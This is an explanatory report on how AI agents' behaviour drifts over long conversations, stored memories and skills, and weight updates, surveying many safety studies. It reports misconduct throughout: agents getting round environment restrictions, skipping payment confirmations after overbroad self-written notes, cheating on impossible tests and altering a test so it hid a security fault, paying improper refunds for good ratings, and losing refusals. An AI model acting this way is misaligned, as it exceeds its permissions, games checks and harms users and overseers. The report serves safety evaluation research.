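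The Bayesian explanation treats the prompt as evidence. During training the model acquires a range of hypotheses about what kind of text it might be reading, and each example in the prompt raises or lowers their probabilities. This explanation also has difficulty accounting for the effect of example order, since a simple Bayesian calculation gives the same result in any order. It doesn't specify how a network performs the calculation, so it could be true alongside one of the other explanations. A transformer might arrive at roughly Bayesian answers by copying, by gradient steps or by some mixture. The Bayesian explanation is useful to testers because it predicts how fast behaviour should change as a conversation grows.

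### Treating context as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula and tested it. Suppose a model can answer in its usual way or in the manner of some unwanted character. Its odds are the probability of the second divided by the probability of the first. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading some examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

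log odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, and γ sets how much the evidence counts. If α is zero, every example adds the same amount. If α is between zero and one, later examples add less than earlier ones. The logistic function, which also appears in the model of mouse choices, converts the log odds into a probability. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, hardly moving at first, then rising steeply and levelling off near one.

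Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers asked it whether it would say statements such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want". Before each question, they placed up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as one of five characters. Three characters were based on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two on bleak philosophical views. The researchers also varied the prior odds directly by activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the network's internal activity. In the formula, steering adds a term proportional to its strength.

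The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five characters. For the number of examples at which the unwanted character becomes more likely than the usual one, the correlation was 0.97. These correlations are high, but they were checked on steering strengths that the fit had not used, whereas a tester would want to predict a long conversation from a short one, which is harder. The formula also describes averages better than individual answers and allows for only two characters at a time. Every example in the prompt pointed the same way, which is rare in ordinary conversation.

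To see what the curve means for testing, suppose the prior odds of some unwanted behaviour are 1 to 10,000 and each turn of a conversation doubles the odds.

| Turns | Odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 10,000 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 32 to 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 10,000 | 9% |
| 13 | 8,192 to 10,000 | 45% |
| 17 | 131,072 to 10,000 | 93% |

A one-turn test would almost certainly miss this behaviour. The tester would need about 15,000 single prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, but two 17-turn conversations would give a 99 per cent chance.

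Steady doubling is a simplification, because Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the first turn still doubles the odds but α is 0.5 (another invented value), the behaviour becomes more likely than not at turn 177 instead of turn 14, so a 20-turn test would miss it too. The necessary test length depends on the shape of the curve, and researchers have measured several shapes in real models.

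### Accuracy and opinions in long conversations

The best-known figure is a drop in accuracy reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which compares 15 models on six kinds of task. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average when a simulated user revealed the instructions bit by bit than when the model received them all in a single message. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a great deal. The models tended to guess at missing details early, produce a full answer too soon, and keep relying on it after new details had contradicted it.

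*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the cause of the 39 per cent drop. The simulated users were passive and never corrected a wrong assumption, so the models may have misunderstood them without losing any ability. When an added program rewrote the users' messages to make their intention clear, much of the lost performance came back. On this view, the drop is partly a result of how the simulated users behaved. But some real users are just as passive and would get worse answers whatever the cause.

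A model's stated opinions can also change within a session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after an activity. In one activity, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with certain risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions, and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 per cent. GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent when another model tried to persuade it by supplying information.

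Activities without a persuader had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent after researching political topics on its own. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position. After the same research, GPT-5's choices changed in 9.9 per cent of cases, so a test of its opinions alone would have made it look almost unaffected. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions moved within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

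People usually want an assistant to respond to good arguments, so a change of opinion is not always a fault. It is more worrying if the assistant becomes more or less willing to comply with a risky request, because the developer's safety tests will have measured that willingness at the start of a conversation.

### Personas and refusals

Developers train a language model to answer as a helpful, rather reserved assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how well three open models keep to this role. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played up to 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and compared the average with its activity as an ordinary assistant. The difference gave them a scale, the Assistant Axis, on which they could place any later response. They then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other AI models acting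 as users for up to 15 turns.

In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant role. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. This movement carries some risk. When the researchers put a model into a role and then asked a harmful question, models in roles further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

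The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation. It explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The drift therefore did not look like a slow build-up. A model may leave its role because the user has just said something emotional, and return when the user asks for a checklist. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it leads the user to write the latest message.

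*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer sessions. Volunteers donated 57 recordings of real work with AI agents, mostly programming, each with 28 to 2,484 user turns. At chosen points the researchers copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded it. They also asked the same question after a meaningless text of the same length, for comparison. Another model scored each answer from 0 (out of role) to 3 (fully in the assistant's role).

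With one long session as the context, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower than after the meaningless text. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might now answer "Python". The change was usually present at the first measurement and did not grow as the session got longer. Excerpts from unrelated work sessions had a similar effect, so the change seems to come from reading real work of any kind. Summarising old parts of the session, as agents often do to save space, neither removed the change nor made it worse.

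The size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap across all 57 sessions was 0.165 points, and other models used as judges disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. The judges agreed more on how the tested models ranked. In September 2026 Ding and colleagues added newer models. Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Fable 5.1 fell in between. An expressed liking for Python is harmless in itself, but the same context also led some of the older models to break formatting rules and give much longer answers, which could disrupt software that expects a single command.

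Refusals bear more directly on safety, and they do seem to depend on the length of the conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe responses fell over the first eleven turns of hostile conversations and continued to fall in longer ones, reaching 15 per cent in the worst case. The simulated user's messages looked safer as the conversations went on, yet the models' answers did not recover. This suggests that earlier turns affected the answers, but doesn't prove it, because a user can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly through messages that look harmless.

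A longer context can also make a model refuse more often. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that adding large amounts of text shifted agents' refusal rates unpredictably and raised them sharply for some models. Those refusals may have had little to do with safety, since the agents' performance was also collapsing by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models built to read over a million. A simple count of refusals would make an agent look safer when it had only lost track of its task. Some agents refused only after they had begun gathering information or calling outside services, when they might already have done some of the damage.

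### Cases where behaviour levels off or holds steady

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested the common assumption that drift keeps growing over a conversation. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model used as the reference. In one task, three open models had to keep to a strict format while a user made increasingly conflicting requests over eight turns. In another, the models played customers with fixed goals. In both tasks, the distance from the reference fluctuated around a stable level. Restating the goal lowered this level, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model.

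This is encouraging but covers only eight to ten turns, so a slow change like the one in the second invented example would not show up. Dongre and colleagues also found that an unusually large distance tended to shrink at the next turn, and they interpret this as a force pulling the model back. Random measurement error would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one. A stable level can also be bad, because a model that settles at a constant distance from what its user asked for has still drifted.

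Conversations between two models also settle into stable patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) set up 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of one model debated, their wording moved from a shared starting point towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic, and repeated runs ended at roughly the same point. When different models debated, each shifted the other towards its own style, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A tester could learn a model's typical end point by having it talk to a copy of itself, but would need to pair it with other models to find out how far its style can shift.

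Every agent tested in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) showed some tendency to drift from its assigned goal in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. The agents seemed to become more likely to continue earlier patterns as the context grew, which fits the copying account of in-context learning.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and was told to maximise profit, while messages from colleagues and news reports pressed it to buy shares in cleaner companies. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share of money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

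The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Some of the others appeared to recognise the right goal but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. The same model with the same instructions could pass or fail depending on what was in its context when the test began. Agents increasingly take over work from other agents, so a test that always starts with a clean record leaves out a common situation.

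### Failures that appeared in long runs at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, in which the company gave some of its staff monitored access to a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. When it ran into a restriction on its working environment, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way round, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In some cases each step looked acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

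OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

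The account leaves it unclear whether the model's behaviour changed during the long runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, which is a change within the session. But it also stresses that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted. Suppose an agent has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted act at every step. A 20-step test has a 0.2 per cent chance of catching such an act, while a 10,000-step run has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. The short test would probably miss the problem even though the agent's behaviour hadn't drifted. The account is therefore strong evidence that short tests can mislead, but weaker evidence of drift.

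### What longer tests of the same snapshot can catch

A defender of snapshot tests could argue, largely correctly, that none of this requires a new kind of evaluation. With the weights fixed, a long session is just a longer input, which testers can supply before release. Nearly all the measurements above came from such tests, and OpenAI turned its incidents into new tests. Ding and colleagues showed that testers can even question a copy of a real working session without disturbing the original.

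Some of the results also make testing easier than it might seem. If a change appears early and then stays, as it did in most of the coding sessions, a tester can find it without running a session to the end. For behaviour that depends mainly on the latest message, testing a variety of subjects matters more than running long sessions. A change that appears late and suddenly takes the most testing, because there is little sign of it in the early turns. The formula from Bigelow and colleagues might eventually help to predict such changes, but they tested it on small models with very uniform prompts.

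The main limit on testing is that it can't cover every conversation. Even if a user had only three possible messages at each turn, they could produce 177,147 different conversations of eleven turns and more than 10²³ of fifty. Testers have to sample, and may miss the conversations that matter, particularly when an attacker is looking for them. Existing tests also cover only a small part of the range of possible sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the benchmarks for harmful change within a session as limited to specific domains and isolated from one another. The experiments on personas and goals ran for 15 to 40 turns or steps, while the longest donated work session had 2,484 user turns.

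It is also hard to make these tests realistic. Simulated users may be more passive than real ones, a point raised in the dispute over lost accuracy. Recorded sessions contain real users, but usually another model's answers. In the coding comparison, all 23 models read a session produced by a Claude model, so the result does not show how each would have changed in response to its own work. Testing that requires letting each model run and its early mistakes affect what follows, which costs more and produces a different history each time.

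If nothing is saved, these changes in behaviour end with the session, so testers have to cover only the individual sessions people are likely to have, not every history a user could build up over months. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, changes can carry over, and testers have to consider those longer histories too.

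## How stored memories and skills change an agent across sessions

An agent that saves notes can carry a change in its behaviour from one session into the next. The agent chooses what to put in the notes, and the software around it loads them into the context window when a new session starts.

### From one task to the next

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, divide an agent at step t into four parts, each of which can change:

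A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Θ stands for the weights, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for workflows (the rules for dividing work between steps or agents). A skill is a saved procedure, often with program code, that the agent can run again. In the experiments below, Θ stays the same and one or more of the other parts change.

A customer-service agent might work for a company that forbids refunds after 30 days. A customer with an older purchase complains, the agent gives in and pays, and the customer's feedback is a five-star rating. The agent then proposes updates to itself, such as a note that offering refunds early pleases customers or one about a faulty product. It selects one update or none, and commits any it selects by writing it to its file, which turns A_t into A_(t+1). If it selected the refund note, a search through the file finds that note when the next customer complains,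 because the note resembles the new case, and the agent offers a refund that nobody has asked for.

Much of the danger lies in the selection step. In the survey's model, selection depends on an estimate of how useful the update is and on a check that the agent has permission to make it. Usefulness is easy to estimate because the agent receives ratings and test results automatically. The permission check covers only the restrictions that someone has written down. Chen and colleagues write that a successful update has "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store the interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieve the ones most similar to the current task. That procedure does not examine why the feedback was good.

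Some invented numbers show how this can favour a shortcut. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 10 of every 100 improper refund requests and declines the other 90. Every refund earns five stars, but only one refusal in five does. If the agent stores only its five-star cases, its memory will hold 10 refunds and 18 refusals, so refunds make up 36 per cent of its memory but only 10 per cent of its behaviour. If it then pays refunds in the same proportion as in its memory, and the cycle repeats, the share of refunds reaches 74 per cent after the second round and 93 per cent after the third. Each round multiplies the odds of a refund by five, because a refund is five times as likely as a refusal to earn five stars. A real agent doesn't copy its memory this exactly, and its training discourages the shortcut, but this drift can happen without an attacker or bad advice.

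Selection can also discard cautions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could flood a memory with near-copies of a safety note until the routine that merges similar entries removes the original. The memory would then no longer contain the restriction, although an agent with fixed weights would still have whatever caution its training gave it.

Keeping notes doesn't guarantee that an agent learns from them. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks repeatedly and counted the tokens they used. GenericAgent used about 68 per cent fewer tokens with practice. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, barely improved, and it used more tokens when unrelated tasks came in between. More memory can also make an agent perform worse. In *Hippo* (2026), existing memory systems performed better at first as their memories grew, but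 then fell below an agent with no memory.

### Lost refusals and learned shortcuts

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls unintended harmful change in self-improving agents "misevolution". In one of its memory experiments, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model for programming, worked through a standard set of software repairs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent without the strategies to 54.4 per cent with them, and the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The strategies also made the prompt longer, which can change refusals by itself, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect came from their content.

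Another of their experiments tested for shortcuts like the refund. It used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models of 2025 did what had earned good ratings before, against the interests of the user or the company. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. They clearly caused the failures, but the researchers had written the histories by hand, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a history itself.

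In a longer simulation, a service agent built its own history over 100 rounds and answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund after round 50 and received a high rating. A safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. This was a single run with few queries, so it shows only that such a sudden change can happen.

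Saved tools can cause similar problems. A program that unpacks archive files may work well on a trusted archive, but a malicious one can contain file paths that lead outside the chosen folder. When Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task and then a riskier one of the same kind, the models acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of the second tasks on average. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) compared agents that build up skills with agents that do not. Building skills raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 settings and harm on malicious tasks in 17, partly because a successful run can save an unsafe step along with a useful procedure.

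### Harmless tasks and harmful behaviour

Agents can become more likely to follow harmful instructions even when they have learned from no bad examples or malicious requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from benign tasks, such as using websites or doing chores in a simulated house, then tested them on harmful instructions. With a memory prepared in advance, the attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. For GPT-4o on a test of browser agents, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

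In another version, the agent added lessons to its memory after each task and retrieved the three most relevant at each step. The researchers tested it in the simulated house after every 20 steps. Attack success rose early and stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B on a web benchmark, attack success rose from about 52 to just over 55 per cent. Zhao and colleagues read this as a continuing decline in safety, but three points on 657 test cases is a small rise, and chance could account for much of it.

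To find out whether the longer prompt was responsible, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success on the browser test.

| Model | Before learning | With memories | With extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
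| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore matters much more than their length. The control isn't quite neutral, because the replacement text expanded on the agent's instructions, including its safety requirements, which may have made the agent more careful. Unrelated text of the same length would have been a better comparison.

Three annotators then examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memory had supplied either an action that is dangerous in some settings, such as lighting something, or a general routine for completing tasks. A record of completed tasks contains many examples of continuing but hardly any of when to stop. In a smaller group, the agent had only learned from the memory to write its plan in the right format, so it could now carry out a harmful instruction it had previously bungled. This group made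 up 18 to 39 per cent of the cases in the house, depending on the model. These agents had become more capable but no more willing to do harm, and an attack success rate doesn't separate the two.

One remedy is to store refusals as well. When the researchers mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience and kept its refusals in memory, attack success rose much less, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests, so its success on ordinary work fell.

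### Notes that go further than the user did

Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and in some cases researchers chose what went into the memory. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, and let them write their own notes. In one experiment, a user grew impatient with an agent's questions during a small programming chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it to stop asking. A typical note from Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

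In a new session, the agent faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as paying $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from programming chores, but the agents skipped the check about as often on everyday tasks as on programming ones.

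The agent can make the error when writing the note or when reading it. In an audit of 599 notes, 93 per cent recorded broader permission than the user had given. To separate the two sources of error, the researchers also gave agents the raw transcript of the chore, which still showed how minor it was. The agents then skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of runs, usually less often than with notes but far more often than with no memory. Better notes would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

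Another experiment taught agents the legitimate habit of updating outdated software tests to match correct code. After ten sessions of this, the agents attempted ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the ten sessions raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent, but raised Sonnet 4.6's by only four percentage points. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the comparison, went from 18 to 19 per cent.

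Despite that near-null result, Fable 5's own notes can change its behaviour. After conversations with users who complained that earlier feedback had been too soft, the model claimed to find flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, compared with at most 4 per cent without memory. A tester who had tried only the cheating task would have concluded that memory makes little difference to this model.

### A twin that does not learn

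An agent may fail a safety test after three weeks of use because of its memory, because the test is so hard that it would have failed on the first day, or because of an unlucky run. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each learning agent with a control that had the same model and tasks but could not update itself. If both fail, learning probably did not cause the failure.

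The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files of her email, appointments, finances and health records. They went through 48 sequences of ordinary tasks followed by safety tests. Depending on the sequence, an agent could change its memory, its standing instructions, or its tools and skills. Learning raised the share of test tasks they completed from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. It also led to 316 safety failures in 720 tests, while the twins had none.

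The zero, however, follows from how the researchers chose the tests. An automated search rewrote each test several times, looking for a version that the twin passed and the learning agent failed. The result shows that such failures exist and that learning caused them, but the rate of 44 per cent does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Counting every version that the search tried gives a fairer comparison. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the twins failed 833 (24 per cent). In 242 cases only the twin failed, so a single run could easily mislead. Even the eight-point gap may be too large, because the search favoured tests that the learning agent was likely to fail.

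Some of the failures are also debatable. One agent had made it a permanent rule to include the user's insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork. It later put these numbers and her bank details into a message to a friend about dinner, but the user had asked for both in the test request. This counts as a failure only if an assistant should sometimes withhold information that its user wants to send.

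Agents failed in 56 per cent of tests after changes to their tools and skills, compared with 39 per cent for standing instructions and 37 per cent for memory. One changed tool no longer hid sensitive data unless the agent switched that option on. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its answer goes out. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped 89 per cent of the harmful outputs in the memory tests but only 55 per cent in the tool and skill tests, because an agent's reasoning can look normal when the fault is in the code it calls.

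### From test environments to products

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models inside OpenClaw and Hermes-Agent, two agent frameworks that people can install and use. In a first chat, a user made a dubious claim, for example that nobody should ever throw belongings away. In a new session, the user asked for related work, such as a guide to decluttering for clients. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6 per cent of runs where it had not. Part of this gap could arise because an agent that readily agrees with users is more likely both to save the claim and to repeat it. When the researchers compared runs of the same task by the same model in the same framework, the gap was still 25.3 percentage points.

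Newer models failed less often in Hermes-Agent, where the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. The latest models also saved fewer of the claims, but a saved claim still raised their failure rate from 16.8 to 40.8 per cent. The framework mattered about as much as the model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6 per cent of runs in Hermes-Agent and 20.7 per cent in OpenClaw, so a result for a model in one product may be badly wrong for the same model in another.

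The direction of the effect probably carries over to deployed products, since it appears with different models, tasks and kinds of memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in both a simple memory and the more structured A-MEM. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because researchers design the later tasks so that the remembered habit is wrong, and nobody knows how often that happens to real users. Liang and colleagues also loaded the notes automatically, whereas a product with thousands of notes may never retrieve the harmful one. *Practice Makes Unsafe* found that harm in new sessions was rarer than unsafe skills, because the agent still had to find the skill and use it. On the other hand, a real agent accumulates notes for months, while the experiments mostly used short histories.

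Several simple remedies partly work. Shao and colleagues told their agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, which reduced the attack success rate from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent, still far above the original 0.6 per cent. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a strong instruction not to save such claims lowered the failure rate of one model, MiniMax-M3, to about that of runs that had saved nothing. But an agent that saves less also remembers less of what its user wants it to remember.

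### One memory for many agents

The agents described so far each have their own memory. A company can also let all the running copies of an agent, usually called instances, read from and write to one shared memory, so that a solution found by one copy helps them all. A bad note spreads the same way. If the refund agent's copies shared a memory, one customer's five-star rating could change how they treat every other customer.

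Sharing a memory also exposes every user to rare accidents in anyone's session. Suppose one session in 10,000 produces a harmful note. A user with a private memory and five sessions a week has a 0.05 per cent chance of getting one that week. If 5,000 sessions a day all write to one shared memory, the chance is 39 per cent on the first day and 97 per cent by the end of the week. But testers have only one memory to examine instead of one for each user, and a correction reaches everyone at once. As with shared weights, all users still have the same product on any given day.

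Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a much stronger claim about groups of agents. They argue that a society of agents that keeps improving itself in complete isolation must lose its safety. In their model, an ideal probability distribution over texts, π*, represents safe behaviour. In each round the agents generate a finite number of texts, and every agent then adjusts its weights to fit those texts as closely as possible. Rare but important safe behaviours may be missing from the sample, and then nothing in the training maintains them. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, gives

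I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where I measures how much the agents' weights reveal about safe behaviour. Without outside information this amount cannot grow, just as a photocopy of a photocopy cannot recover a detail that the first copy lost.

However, the inequality allows the amount to stay the same, so proving a loss also requires the assumption that agents retrain on limited samples of their own output. Agents with fixed weights and a text memory do not retrain, so they keep everything their weights contained at release. Their behaviour can still get worse, as the experiments show, but this theorem doesn't make it inevitable. Complete isolation is also unusual, because most agents have users who complain and developers who step in. The argument is a good reason to keep outside correction in any system that trains on its own output, but it has little bearing on agents that only take notes.

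### Reading and deleting what an agent has stored

Barez considers memory easier to repair than weights because someone can find a bad entry and delete it. He is clearly right in one respect, because if the weights are fixed, erasing everything the agent has stored returns it to the state that the testers examined. A developer who saves regular copies of the memory can also restore one from before a bad note appeared. Both repairs discard useful learning too, so in practice people will want to remove only the harmful note.

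Erasing a memory can sometimes show clearly which behaviour depends on it. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and recorded what they learned. One discovered that it could make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from its files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, the most that the original blocks allowed. Its scores on three other goals did not change. This evidence comes from one agent and one skill, which was distinctive enough for the researchers to find by looking for it.

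A harmful note can be hard to recognise. "Do not ask for confirmation" looks like an ordinary preference, so a filter for malicious text is unlikely to stop it. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of how broad a note was did not reliably predict how much harm it would do. Reading the memory file is therefore a poor substitute for testing the agent with the file loaded.

Even when someone knows what to delete, copies of the information may survive elsewhere. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, stored a secret code in a small model's memory, let the system write a summary of its records, and then deleted the original record. A single direct question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. The same question never recovered it from a matching system that had not received the code, so the model was not guessing. When they also deleted or rebuilt every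 summary that drew on the record, recovery fell to zero. That required a complete log of which entries were derived from which others, and a product may not keep such a log.

Information can also survive in records that have no link to the deleted one. A user who deletes a message about an illness may have mentioned the clinic, the medicine and the days off work in other conversations. *MemCut* (2026) deleted the session in which a user revealed a fact, along with everything derived from it. The assistant then answered correctly less often, but the remaining records still contained enough to recover 85 to 99 per cent of the facts. Searching for and removing up to ten more entries left 48 to 86 per cent recoverable.

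These two experiments concern secrets, and deletion may affect habits differently. Mao and colleagues had users ask the agent to correct or delete a saved claim. After two such requests, the failure rate fell to the level of runs that had never saved the claim, even though about 75 per cent of the saved claims were still in the notes. In *AfterDeleteBench*, by contrast, the record was gone but the agent still revealed the secret. Inspecting the files would have been misleading in both cases, so the only reliable way to check a deletion is to rerun the original tests, preferably alongside a copy of the agent that never had the entry.

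Deleting a note also fails to undo what the agent did while it had the note. In one case from *The Memory Trap*, a faulty permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, and a correct test caught the fault. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes about repairing tests changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. Deleting the notes would stop the agents from doing this again, but the altered test would stay in the project and pass despite the fault.

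## How updating the weights changes behaviour that was tested

A developer can delete a bad note from an agent's memory but can't remove a change in the weights the same way, because training makes small changes to a huge number of them. The same weights produce both the behaviour that training was meant to improve and the behaviour that passed the safety test.

### One gradient step and two tasks

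Training a network on a new task can change its answers on an old one, even when the network has only two weights. Suppose the output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input, and both weights start at 1. The network already gives the right answer, 2, on an old task with inputs (1, 1). A developer then trains it on a new task with inputs (1, 0), where the right answer is 3. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. At a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step raises the first weight to 2 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is 0. The output on the new task improves from 1 to 2, but the output on the old task rises from 2 to 3 and is now wrong.

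Training on some other inputs would not have changed the old answer. For example, if the new task had used (1, −1), each step would have raised one weight by as much as it lowered the other. The old answer depends only on the sum of the weights, which would have stayed at 2.

Large networks behave in roughly the same way. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the two losses, a small step on the new task changes the old loss by about

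−η g_old · g_new + ½ η² g_newᵀ H g_new

The product g_old · g_new is positive when training on either task would move the weights in similar directions, so training on the new task also improves performance on the old one. If the product is negative, performance on the old task gets worse. H describes how sharply the old loss curves upwards in each direction. This curvature matters even when g_old is zero, as in the two-weight example, where the network already performed the old task perfectly.

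In 2025, Yi and colleagues proposed SafeGrad, a method that removes from each update the part that conflicts with a safety objective. On harmless training data they found almost no conflict, with a cosine of 0.02 between the training gradient and the safety gradient, where −1 would mean direct opposition. Yet training on harmless data can weaken refusals. Curvature may explain this, because a step at right angles to the safety gradient can still move the weights in a direction where the safety loss rises steeply. Nobody has shown that this is what happens.

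Developers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares it to adding a sticky note to a cookbook. Removing the extra weights restores the original model exactly. While they are attached, however, they contribute to every answer, so earlier test results are no more reliable than they would be after ordinary training.

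### Forgotten skills and weakened refusals

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, observed catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, with two languages new to their models, Manchu and Kalamang. After ordinary fine-tuning on one and then the other, the model forgot so much of at least one language that it translated worse than a model that only had the material in its context window.

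A skill that seems lost may still be in the network. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, interference between tasks is less catastrophic than it looks, because the network often preserves its knowledge of the earlier task, much as the rat's lever-pressing was suppressed rather than lost. A low score after an update therefore does not prove that a dangerous ability is gone, and a little further training may bring it back.

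The same kind of update can also erode safety training, but this is harder to notice. Users complain when a model forgets how to translate. If it loses some of its refusals instead, it can still do everything it did before, so its scores on ordinary benchmarks may stay the same or rise. Its capabilities are intact but a propensity has changed, and only a test that includes harmful requests would detect that.

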